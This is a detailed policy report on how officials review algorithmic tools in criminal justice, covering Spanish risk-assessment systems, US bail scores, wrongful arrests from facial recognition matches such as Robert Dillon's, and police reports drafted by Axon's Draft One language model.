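Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a questionnaire about the incident and the people involved, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. In an outside audit in 2022, the Eticas Foundation reported that officers kept the software's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

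In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will commit another violent crime. They assess up to 43 factors, and the result can influence decisions about temporary release and parole. Press reports in 2021 said that staff disagreed with the result in only about 3 per cent of cases.

These numbers may well reflect rubber-stamping, but the design of each system also raises the agreement rate. VioGén lets officers raise a risk level but not lower it. An officer who thinks the software has exaggerated the danger has to leave the level alone, and the statistics count this as acceptance. In both systems, the people who use the tool also supply many of its inputs. If a prison psychologist decides that a prisoner copes badly with stress, that opinion is already part of the score, so a psychologist who accepts the score is partly agreeing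 with their own judgment. A psychologist who disliked the result could also change an answer, and no override would appear in the records.

Spain also has no comparison group like Dane County's odd-numbered cases. Without knowing how often officers would have picked the same level unaided, nobody can tell how much of the 95 per cent agreement is deference. VioGén is changing few decisions if officers would have matched it in 90 per cent of cases anyway, but many if they would have matched it in only 60 per cent.

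| Setting | Departures from the tool | Why the figure is hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, 2017–18 | 24.5% | The rate was 30.1% even when the commissioner did not see the advice |
| Mid-Atlantic city, 2016–20 | 18% | Most judges' overrides made decisions less accurate |
| VioGén, 2022 audit | About 5% | Officers can only raise the level |
| RisCanvi, 2021 reports | About 3% | Staff supply many of the judgments behind the score |

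The figures are also getting old. Spain introduced a new version of VioGén in 2025, and officers may respond to it differently.

### Why officials ignore some tools and accept others

Lack of time can't fully explain why some officials defer to risk scores, because American bail judges decide in minutes and still override them often. Experienced judges can decide quickly by relying on habits they formed before the tool was introduced. A rushed official without such habits is more likely to use the score as a shortcut.

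Professional status probably matters too. Judges are used to making their own decisions and explaining them in public, and in Dane County two lawyers gave the commissioner reasons to depart from the score. Police officers work under superiors who may have told everyone to use the system. This is only a plausible guess, because no study has compared judges and police officers using the same tool.

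Kentucky provides better evidence on blame, but fear of blame can push decisions in either direction. In Kentucky, it made judges more willing to follow advice to release. It should also make judges afraid to reject a recommendation to detain, yet judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of those recommendations. The law there directs judges to release most defendants, which may have protected them from blame as the advice did in Kentucky. In Spain, fear of blame alone would lead officers to raise risk levels often, since nobody criticises them for giving a woman too much protection. They seldom do, perhaps because following the software's level protects them enough from blame, or because a higher level commits police time that they do not have.

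Paperwork also adds to the effort of an override. Kentucky asked for only a couple of words over the phone, which hardly discourages anyone. Having to justify each override to a superior, as the hypothetical probation officer described earlier must, would probably discourage more people. None of these studies varied the paperwork while keeping everything else the same, so its separate effect is unknown.

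An agency can alter some of these conditions without changing the score. For example, it could show the prediction but leave out the recommendation. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, which found that release rates fell by half after the immigration agency removed recommendations to release. That agency changed the predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not account for all of the fall. An agency could also let officers correct a score in either direction or, as Dane County did, have one person assess the factors and another review the result.

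### Do courts rely too much on risk scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges over-rely on risk scores, and that this should ease fears of automation bias. They cite frequent overrides, the lack of any effect in Dane County and the fading influence of the Virginia tool. Laboratory studies seem to support this. In one, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm and would have done better to rely on it more.

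The claim holds for one kind of over-reliance, since American judges plainly do not let a tool make all their decisions. But a judge can ignore good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next, and an average across cases will hide both. In Dane County, people with a score of 5 were 13 percentage points less likely to get a signature bond when the commissioner could see the PSA. Danser and colleagues found that the scores separated people poorly, so the extra cash bail orders look like over-reliance.

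In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate also dropped, by nearly 14 percentage points, when the score for new crime moved from 5 to 6 and the recommendation changed to detention. The tool sorts a more detailed 30-point score into these six groups, so two people on either side of the line can have almost the same risk. A judge weighing the risk itself would treat them almost the same. In Kentucky, judges also changed their decisions in response to a recommendation that contained no new information about the defendant.

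The studies behind the claim also come overwhelmingly from the United States and concern judges, who may be the officials least likely to defer. Many of the studies are weak. A review of 22 observational studies found that risk tools were associated with less imprisonment and slightly less reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Most laboratory participants were members of the public reading short, tidy descriptions, not officials with heavy caseloads. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that findings about a few tools, mostly in American courts, may not hold elsewhere, and their conclusion is not a reason for confidence about police or prison staff.

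### What an override rate can show

The best and worst of the mid-Atlantic judges had similar override rates, which is the clearest evidence that counting overrides does not measure the quality of review. An invented example shows how much two reviewers with similar override rates can differ in quality. In it, three people each review 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
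| Overrides | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Correct scores spoiled | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 180 | 100 |

Ana and Ben have the same override rate, but Ana removes more than half of the errors and Ben nearly doubles them. An agency that set a target override rate of 10 per cent would be satisfied with Ben and worried about Cleo, even though Cleo, who approves everything, does less harm than Ben.

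An override rate very close to zero is still a good reason to investigate, especially if officials have little time or cannot change the result. Investigators have to find out what officials would have decided without the tool, and whether their overrides correct more errors than they cause. Dane County could answer the first question only because it withheld the score in half of its cases. Answering the second in the mid-Atlantic city required years of court records and judges who had received their cases almost at random.

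## Police using facial recognition results

When police search a database for an unknown face, the results help determine who becomes the suspect, whereas a judge who reads a risk score already has a defendant in court. Police then collect evidence about the suspect, so a wrong match can influence the evidence they later use to check it.

British forces rely on a trained operator and then the investigating officer to check the results of these after-the-event searches. American police often add a photo line-up and may ask a judge for an arrest warrant.

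The case of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, shows how each of these checks can fail. Police arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a city he says he had never visited. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and he is now suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out the investigation almost day by day. It gives Dillon's side, and no court has yet ruled on most of its claims.

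### From a camera still to a "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an employee played the surveillance footage for a police officer, who photographed the computer screen with his phone. In the photographs the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

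Whoever runs a search should first decide whether the image is good enough. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and scores how closely it matches the template of each stored photograph. A bad image still produces a template and usually a list of faces, but nobody can recover the missing detail later. The complaint alleges that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search for the smaller department, submitted the phone pictures without checking their quality.

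The restaurant manager had told the investigator that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. The man also seems to have ordered online or through an app, which would have left an account or payment record. According to the complaint, the police asked for neither the footage nor the record.

In December the sergeant emailed the investigator that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". The complaint says the sergeant did not mention how many other people the software had listed, how they had scored or how poor the image was, and the investigator apparently didn't ask.

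A facial recognition score of 93 per cent measures how similar the templates made from two pictures are, on a scale that the software's designers chose. It does not mean there is a 93 per cent chance that the pictures show the same person. If the database is large enough, a stranger's picture can also get a very high score.

### Ten lookalikes in ten million photographs

Suppose a database holds 10 million photographs, each of a different person. At the threshold the police use, the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search compares the offender's face with every photograph, so the expected number of innocent people above the threshold is:

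10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the offender is in the database and the software finds him, the list has 11 candidates, and one picked at random has a 1 in 11 chance of being the offender. If he isn't in the database, the list has 10 candidates, all innocent. A detective who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should give a randomly chosen candidate about a 1 in 22 chance of being the offender, or less than 5 per cent.

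At an error rate of one in a million, a search that makes 10 million comparisons would return about 10 images of lookalikes. A database twice the size would produce about twice as many. FACES, a face database that at least 196 law enforcement agencies could search in 2022, held more than 38.5 million images. At the same error rate, a search of it would return about 38 wrong images, although some might show the same lookalike.

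The ranking helps when the offender is in the database, since he will usually be near the top if the picture is clear. But the police rarely know in advance whether he is there, so the person checking the list has to be willing to reject every face on it.

### How well people compare similar faces

Comparing faces from a candidate list is harder than comparing two random strangers, because the software has already removed everybody who looks different. The complaint cites an average error rate of about 30 per cent for professional examiners on simulated searches.

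That figure is consistent with an experiment by the psychologist David White and colleagues, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). They asked people to find a target face in lists that software had drawn from a large collection of passport photographs. Students got more than half of the lists of adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, while specially trained examiners had an error rate about 20 percentage points lower. Experience with the software did not seem to be enough without expert training.

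In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues tested face matching on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The median AUC, the measure of ranking ability used earlier for risk tools, was 0.93 for forensic face examiners, 0.83 for people with an unusual natural talent for faces, and 0.68 for students. Combining one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings.

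This is good evidence for using people and software together, but in the experiment each rated the faces independently. An examiner who works through a candidate list sees only faces that the software has already rated as similar, and may also see their scores. Even a skilled examiner will wrongly accept some lookalikes. If an examiner wrongly accepts 1 in 10, and the list contains 10 innocent people, the chance of accepting at least one of them is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

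Information about a candidate's past can also distort the comparison. The complaint describes a 2015 case in which a Jacksonville analyst sent officers a man's photograph with his criminal history and said he was the likely offender, although the software had reported low confidence. With that information, the officers could no longer judge the face on its own. The complaint also says that in Dillon's case, no second examiner looked at the result before the sergeant sent it on.

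### Enquiries that should have cleared Dillon

The investigator is supposed to find evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face. On the day of the email, the investigator phoned Dillon, who said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had only ever passed the Jacksonville Beach exit on the highway. He also described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, the investigator replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man in the video.

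The investigator later asked for records from automatic number plate cameras, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The cameras may have missed a car, or Dillon could have travelled another way, but the records made it even harder to explain how he could be a regular at a restaurant five hours' drive away. The complaint says the investigator never tried to resolve that contradiction or compared the scar with the footage.

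#### Why the witness picked the same man

In January 2024 an officer showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". More than two months had passed since the night in question, when she had been busy and had not seen or heard everything the man did. The police never showed photographs to the girl.

A line-up normally tests whether the witness can distinguish the suspect from fillers, who are people known to be innocent. Officers usually choose fillers who resemble the suspect. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the man in the video. The fillers resembled Dillon, so they probably looked less like the man the manager remembered, and Dillon would stand out even though he was innocent. The complaint argues that the manager's choice "merely repeats" the match rather than confirming it.

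Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 per cent of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 86 per cent (60 ÷ 70). If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom they pick 50 per cent of the time, a pick raises it only to 55 per cent (60 ÷ 110), though the witness may be just as confident.

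Police could make the line-up fairer by taking the fillers from the same candidate list, so that they all resembled the offender, but one of the fillers might then be the offender.

According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests that followed face searches in the United States. In two others, involving Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer confirmed the match by eye. Parks spent ten days in jail although he had been miles from the scene.

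### What the judge did not know

Before signing a warrant, a judge has to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The suspect is not there to object, so the judge depends on what the police disclose.

Dillon's file had no new entries for about six months before the investigator applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024. The application reported the "93% match" and said the manager had picked the same man. A judge reading it would have seen what looked like two separate identifications, and signed it the next day. According to the complaint, the investigator did not tell the judge that:

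- the man in the video was a regular customer, while Dillon lived more than 300 miles away
- number plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county
- Dillon had denied being there and described a prominent scar
- the search had used a poor-quality image
- the department's own policy treated face matches strictly as investigative leads
- the manager had not witnessed the man's approach to the girl
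- the manager had seen all six photographs together, although the application called the line-up "sequential".

Any of the first three could have prompted a careful judge to ask questions, but a judge can't weigh facts that the application omits.

A sheriff's deputy from Robert Dillon's home county arrested him in front of his wife. Dillon was the man named in the warrant, so checking his identity against it would not have revealed the mistake. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out.

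A federal judge in Kentucky considered a similar omission in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. In August 2024, someone tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that a detective searched with a still from the bank's camera. The software pointed to Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident who appeared in an old booking photograph, and to a different man with a Facebook profile. The lawsuit alleges that the two men looked very different but doesn't explain why the detective chose Osorio.

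Police arrested and jailed Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 Judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss his lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to think a judge would have refused the warrant if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing. The lawsuit is at an early stage, and the court has not yet decided whether Osorio's claims are true.

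#### Arrests far from the crime

Both men lived far from the crime scene. So did Angela Lipps, a Tennessee resident whom local officers arrested in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota. The city now faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match. Jalil Richardson lived in North Carolina when the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had also run the search for Dillon, relied on a wrong match in a car theft case. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), he lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

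A search of a database that covers a whole state or country will often produce a lookalike who lives hundreds of miles from the crime. Offenders travel, so the distance doesn't prove the person innocent, but the police should look for evidence that the person made the journey.

The count of 15 wrongful arrests is almost certainly too low. The ACLU's list of states where they happened does not include Kentucky, so it seems to leave out Osorio. Some cases also take years to emerge. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the public did not learn about it until April 2026. We cannot calculate how often searches lead to wrongful arrests without the total number of American searches, but these cases show that several human checks can miss the same error.

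### Investigators who thought a match was evidence

After the National Physical Laboratory's findings on bias, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police forces used these searches. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the report as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", meaning that a match was only an investigative lead. RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the British name for a search made after the event. Some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before they acted, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

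The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures that contained several faces. Police did not always record their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. Without a record, a supervisor can't check how someone became a suspect, and the suspect may never find out.

"Some investigators" could mean a handful or a large minority, and the published accounts do not include the number of innocent people the police arrested or questioned. The findings do not show that British officers usually misuse matches. But an investigator who thinks a match is evidence has no reason to look for corroboration, and better software would not correct that misunderstanding. Professor Pete Fussey, a former police adviser on facial recognition, said that meaningful human scrutiny is a legal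 requirement, yet investigators described in the report accepted the computer's suggestions without further checks.

Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but the British record has since changed. In May, the New Statesman (2026) described the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, as one of a growing number of cases that cast doubt on the technology's reliability.

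Earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition searches before closing a case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This is sensible if the searches identify offenders the police would otherwise miss. But cases about to close often have the least other evidence, so investigators will have little to check a match against.

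### Seconds to decide in the street

Live facial recognition software compares camera images of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When the software reports a match, an officer has only seconds to compare the person with the watchlist photograph before the person walks away.

An officer who stops someone after a match has much less time to check it than a detective does, but the person is there to answer questions. The officer can look for a scar, ask for a name and see identity documents. A wrong match may still cause a frightening and humiliating stop, but officers can discover the mistake within minutes. In Dillon's case, nearly eight months passed between the search and his arrest.

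Police figures for live cameras look much better than the database example above. POST, the UK Parliament's science research office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. The force says its cameras scanned almost half a million people during a trial in Croydon, south London, and produced one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts from about 1.38 million scans, although a civil liberties group disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

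Live facial recognition needs very strict match thresholds to keep false alerts few enough for officers to check. If the Croydon watchlist had held 10,000 people, scanning 500,000 passers-by would have meant 5 billion comparisons. At one false match per million comparisons, officers would have received about 5,000 false alerts, more than anyone could check carefully. Strict thresholds can also make the system miss people on the watchlist, and the number of correct alerts does not show how many it missed.

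British officers can also photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot. The officer decides whom to photograph, so the officer's judgment affects the result before the software runs. Bot Mutiny reports that in South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those selected for these checks in 2025 but about 7 per cent of the population. The comparison is rough because the people police meet are not a random sample of residents. But if officers are biased in whom they choose to scan, checking matches more carefully would not correct that bias.

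### What the police gain

Speed is one of the main arguments for after-the-event searches. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a study by South Wales Police in which identifying someone took about 14 days without the technology and typically minutes with it. The same force used it on footage from a bus and other cameras to find Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. Police arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. An early arrest in a case like this may prevent another attack. Police also use the searches to identify missing people and people who have died.

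The government says facial recognition helps to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year, but it is difficult to know how many the police would have caught without it. In one set of figures that the New Statesman reports, software made 2,126 of 10,431 identifications, and people made the other 80 per cent. The software's share is substantial, but these figures suggest that people still make most identifications.

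Reported match rates vary widely. CaraComp reports that UK police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that 81 of 4,006 searches in Scotland, or about 2 per cent, produced a potential match. The Scottish figure appears to count results that the police considered useful leads, while the UK figure appears to count anything the software returned, so the two should not be compared as success rates. The commissioner concluded that the technology has limited overall effectiveness. The police could fairly reply that a search takes little effort, and that 81 leads may justify 4,000 searches if some of the leads solve serious crimes.

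These benefits are a good reason to let police use searches to find leads, but they do not justify arresting people on a match alone. Requiring corroboration takes some extra police time when the match is right, though a few phone calls and a check of travel or payment records would often be enough.

### Rules that require other evidence

The police departments that arrested Dillon and Osorio already had policies that treated a face match as only a lead. Jacksonville Beach's policy required officers to act on the agency's "own identity determination", but did not explain how to make one. According to the complaint, it set no standard for image quality and did not specify what corroboration officers needed or what they should tell a judge. The training materials for FACES also left the decision about a match to the user without giving a procedure, so each organisation could assume that another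 had checked the match.

Detroit police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They also need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up, so that witnesses are not shown a lookalike chosen only by the software. The city adopted these rules in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested after a face search and a photo line-up. Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a search followed by a photo line-up.

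The table shows how several rules would probably have applied to Dillon, if the complaint's account is right.

| Rule | What it requires | Would it have prevented his arrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville Beach policy | Officers may not act solely on a match | No, it was in force at the time |
| *Osorio* ruling | An arrest needs more than an uncorroborated match | Unclear, because police could cite the line-up |
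| Detroit and Indiana | A match and a line-up are not enough for an arrest | Probably |
| Bans in places such as San Francisco, Boston and Vermont | Police may not use facial recognition | Yes, but police also lose correct leads |

The ACLU counts at least 20 jurisdictions with bans and says Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict police use in other ways. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Britain has no comprehensive law on the subject, and the inspectorate said this makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they need.

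Even a rule like Detroit's depends on what counts as independent evidence. Officers could ask whether they would expect the same evidence if the software had picked an innocent lookalike. A witness might well choose the lookalike from a line-up, so that identification adds little, but officers would not expect his bank card to have paid for the meal or his phone to have been in the restaurant. Such evidence could have corroborated the match if Dillon had been guilty, and its absence should have made the police doubt the match.

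A corroboration rule also needs a duty to disclose evidence against the match. Otherwise an officer could cite one fact that supports the match, leave out three that contradict it, and still comply. The judge should see the image the police searched with, the number of candidates the search returned, and the results of every check on the suspect, including checks that found nothing.

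## Police reports and court papers drafted by language models

The judge who signed the warrant for Robert Dillon relied on an investigator's written account. Software can now draft a police officer's report. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells most of the body cameras American police wear.

### From a recording to a signed report

Suppose the officer who arrests Sam Carter wears an Axon camera. When she stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). She selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length of up to 800 words. She can also type or dictate extra details. A language model turns the transcript and her entries into a first-person narrative, with bracketed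 placeholders where information is missing. She fills in the placeholders, edits the text and types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

The model drafts the report from the recording's audio alone. The U.S. Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local policing, explains that these tools cannot summarise what the video shows, so officers are encouraged to describe events aloud. A nod or a shove appears in the draft only if somebody mentions it. Narrating fills some of these gaps, but it also adds the officer's interpretation to the recording. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the draft may repeat it regardless of what the video shows.

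Axon offers several safeguards. By default, the tool will not draft reports on felonies or arrests, so Carter's officer could use it only if her department had changed that setting. A department can have the software insert absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, or it can require officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words.

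These checks catch an officer who reads nothing, but passing them is weak evidence of a careful review. Anyone skimming the page will notice the squirrels. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet a 10 per cent requirement on a 400-word draft by moving one 40-word paragraph. An officer working in Axon's evidence system can also copy up to half of a draft, in short pieces, before having to sign anything. When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default generate drafts from transcripts but cannot watch the video.

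### Why a draft is harder to check than a score

A judge can compare a risk score with the facts of the case, but a drafted police report is where the court gets many of those facts. The officer therefore has to check the draft against the recording and her own memory.

Some mistakes are obvious. In Heber City, Utah, a draft report described an officer turning into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Small changes of meaning are more dangerous because they are harder to spot. Suppose a shop assistant says of Carter, "I think that's him, but he had his hood up," and the draft records that she identified him. Or suppose Carter says "yeah" to show that he is listening, and the draft records an admission. Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing in the draft shows the officer that something is missing.

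The draft may also change what the officer remembers. By signing Axon's standard statement, she confirms that the report matches her recollection, but she has already read the draft, and some of her recollection may come from it. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, the criminologist and former police officer Ian Adams argued that people remember a report they wrote much better than one they reviewed. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, described the worst outcome as an officer under cross-examination saying, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

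They based this on experience and on general research into writing and memory, not on tests of police officers in court. The worry is still plausible because a trial may take place a year or more after the arrest. The ACLU considers the contamination of memory unsolvable even in theory. Adams suggests that officers first write notes or an outline, have the model turn them into a draft, and then edit every sentence. This would at least have the officer record her own account before seeing the software's, though it would also take some of the time the software is supposed to save.

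### Time saved and report quality

Axon's launch publicity for Draft One quoted an officer who said the officer's agency had spent 82 per cent less time on reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues tested the claim with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, in *No Man's Hand* (2024). They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then timed 755 reports from opening to submission. They found no significant difference. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also showed no significant difference.

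The result rules out a time saving of 82 per cent, but a small saving remains possible. In the version of the analysis that limits the influence of very long reports, the tool made officers about 2 per cent faster, with a margin of error from roughly 20 per cent faster to 20 per cent slower.

One reason is that writing the narrative is only part of the job. Officers also have to enter data on every person and piece of property involved, and many already use templates. The Manchester officers spent a lot of time removing irrelevant material, correcting mistakes and adding what the software had missed. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," said Lieutenant Matthew Barter, who took part in the research and was quoted by Techdirt. Even so, about half of the officers who used the tool believed it had saved them time.

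Some departments report much better results. KQED cites figures from Fort Collins, Colorado, where reports took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. Such comparisons can mislead if officers use the tool mainly for simple incidents, which Axon's default block on felonies and arrests would encourage. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the tool for 90 days and did not adopt it. As in Manchester, review time cut into the savings, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). Manchester didn't buy Draft One either. Adams put the quoted price at around 11 per cent of what the department had left after paying its staff. The department later listed another product, Police Narrative, among its tools, according to Manchester Ink Link's *Manchester Police testing new AI software as possible time-saver for officers*.

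Careful review takes time, so a department that reports a very large saving should find out how much checking its officers do.

There is less evidence on quality. According to Adams and colleagues, Axon's own double-blind study found that AI-drafted reports had better terminology and coherence, and similar completeness and objectivity. In a newer experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors who had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. The supervisors did not know which reports involved AI and could guess no better than chance. They rated the two kinds about equally overall but rated the AI reports lower for accuracy, at about the 36th percentile compared with about the 50th for the others.

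That finding is only suggestive. The supervisors judged how accurate a report seemed rather than counting its errors. Accuracy was also one of six measures, and testing six makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. The AI reports did worse on all six, but the same people rated the same reports on each measure, so the results are not independent.

Supervisors approved about 22 per cent of reports whether or not they were written with AI, although they rated the AI reports as less complete and less accurate. They also could not identify which reports were AI-written, which weakens the ACLU's reading of the study as a sign that experienced managers are not fooled by AI prose. A supervisor's approval is therefore a poor safeguard when an officer has only skimmed the draft.

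Both experiments used reports from early versions of the product, which ran on GPT-4, a model now far out of date. Axon has since added prompts for officers to fill in missing details. A better model should make fewer mistakes about what people said, but as long as the tool uses only audio, it will still miss whatever nobody said aloud.

### The dispute over the first draft

In July 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that Draft One did not save its drafts. The officer pasted the text into a report, and the original disappeared when the window closed. Some police managers could not find out which reports had involved AI. EFF quotes a captain in Lafayette, Indiana, who told a reporter that there was "no way for us to search for these".

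Axon replied that it had copied ordinary police practice, in which departments keep only the final report. Its statement, printed in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, added that a permanent log records each use of the tool. The comparison is weak because an officer ordinarily writes both the early drafts and the final report herself. Draft One writes the first version and the officer is supposed to correct it, so the difference between the two versions is the main record of her review.

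In the invented example below, the shop assistant said that she *thought* the man was Carter.

| First draft | Signed report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "identified Carter" | "thought it was Carter" | The officer corrected the software |
| "identified Carter" | "identified Carter" | The officer missed the software's mistake |
| "thought it was Carter" | "identified Carter" | The officer introduced the mistake |

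Without the first draft, the recording would show that the report was wrong, but not whether the software or the officer had made the mistake. A department also could not measure how many of the software's errors its officers catch.

Axon now lets American agencies keep the original draft, a feature it scheduled for December 2025 in response to new legislation. The setting is off by default, according to the May 2026 guide. It saves only the version the officer saw before editing, which is enough for the comparison above. The system does not store what the officer typed or dictated while generating the draft, so if a sentence has no basis in the recording, nobody can check whether it came from the officer's notes or the model made it up.

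The record also omits the vendor's hidden instructions to the model. Adams argues that neither the officer nor the public should accept this secrecy in a document that can help send someone to prison.

### State laws and prosecutors' policies

California has the stricter of two state laws on AI-drafted reports. Under California Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, a report must name each AI program used and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the tool and which recordings it drew on.

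A California department therefore has to switch on Axon's retention setting. A related option deletes drafts when the department deletes the recordings they were based on. The department has to be careful with this option because the law may require it to keep the drafts longer. The law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or improves an officer's dictated report, but it arguably doesn't cover an officer typing notes into a general chatbot.

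Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025) covers any police record made wholly or partly with generative AI, which would include records made with the chatbot. It requires a disclaimer and a certificate that the author has read the record and reviewed it for accuracy. But departments do not have to keep the draft, so the evidence of review would be the same signature whether the officer studied every line or read none.

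A 2026 bill would have required Utah police to publish which safeguards they turn on, such as the minimum edit or the inserted errors, and whether officers can bypass them. It passed the state Senate 28 to 0 but failed in the House in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

Prosecutors can impose their own conditions, because they decide which reports to use. In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that they would not accept narratives produced with AI assistance. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, published the following year, a spokesperson said their main concern was that a small, unintended error could spoil good police work.

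Elsewhere, prosecutors have issued warnings while police keep adopting the tools. The Wayne County prosecutor in Detroit urged caution in September 2026 as a small but growing number of Michigan departments adopted them (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*). In November, prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies about disclosing AI use in narratives (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

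Even an outright ban depends on disclosure, because if supervisors with two decades' experience can't recognise an AI draft, a prosecutor probably can't either. PCE's *Integrating AI* (2025), a guide for prosecutors, sensibly advises them to find out which tools their local police are adopting.

### Judges who signed faulty drafts

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion with invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. Henry Wingate in Mississippi had issued an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law at issue. Both cases were civil, but both judges also hear criminal cases.

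Senator Chuck Grassley asked the judges to explain, and published their answers that October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft Wingate's order. Both judges said the documents had gone out before the usual checks. Neals adopted a written AI policy. Wingate now has a second clerk review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

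Wingate's remedy suits the problem because anyone can look up a citation and see whether the case exists. Opposing lawyers do this routinely, and lawyers in the New Jersey case spotted the errors. An omission from a police report is much harder to find, since someone has to watch the footage and know what to look for.

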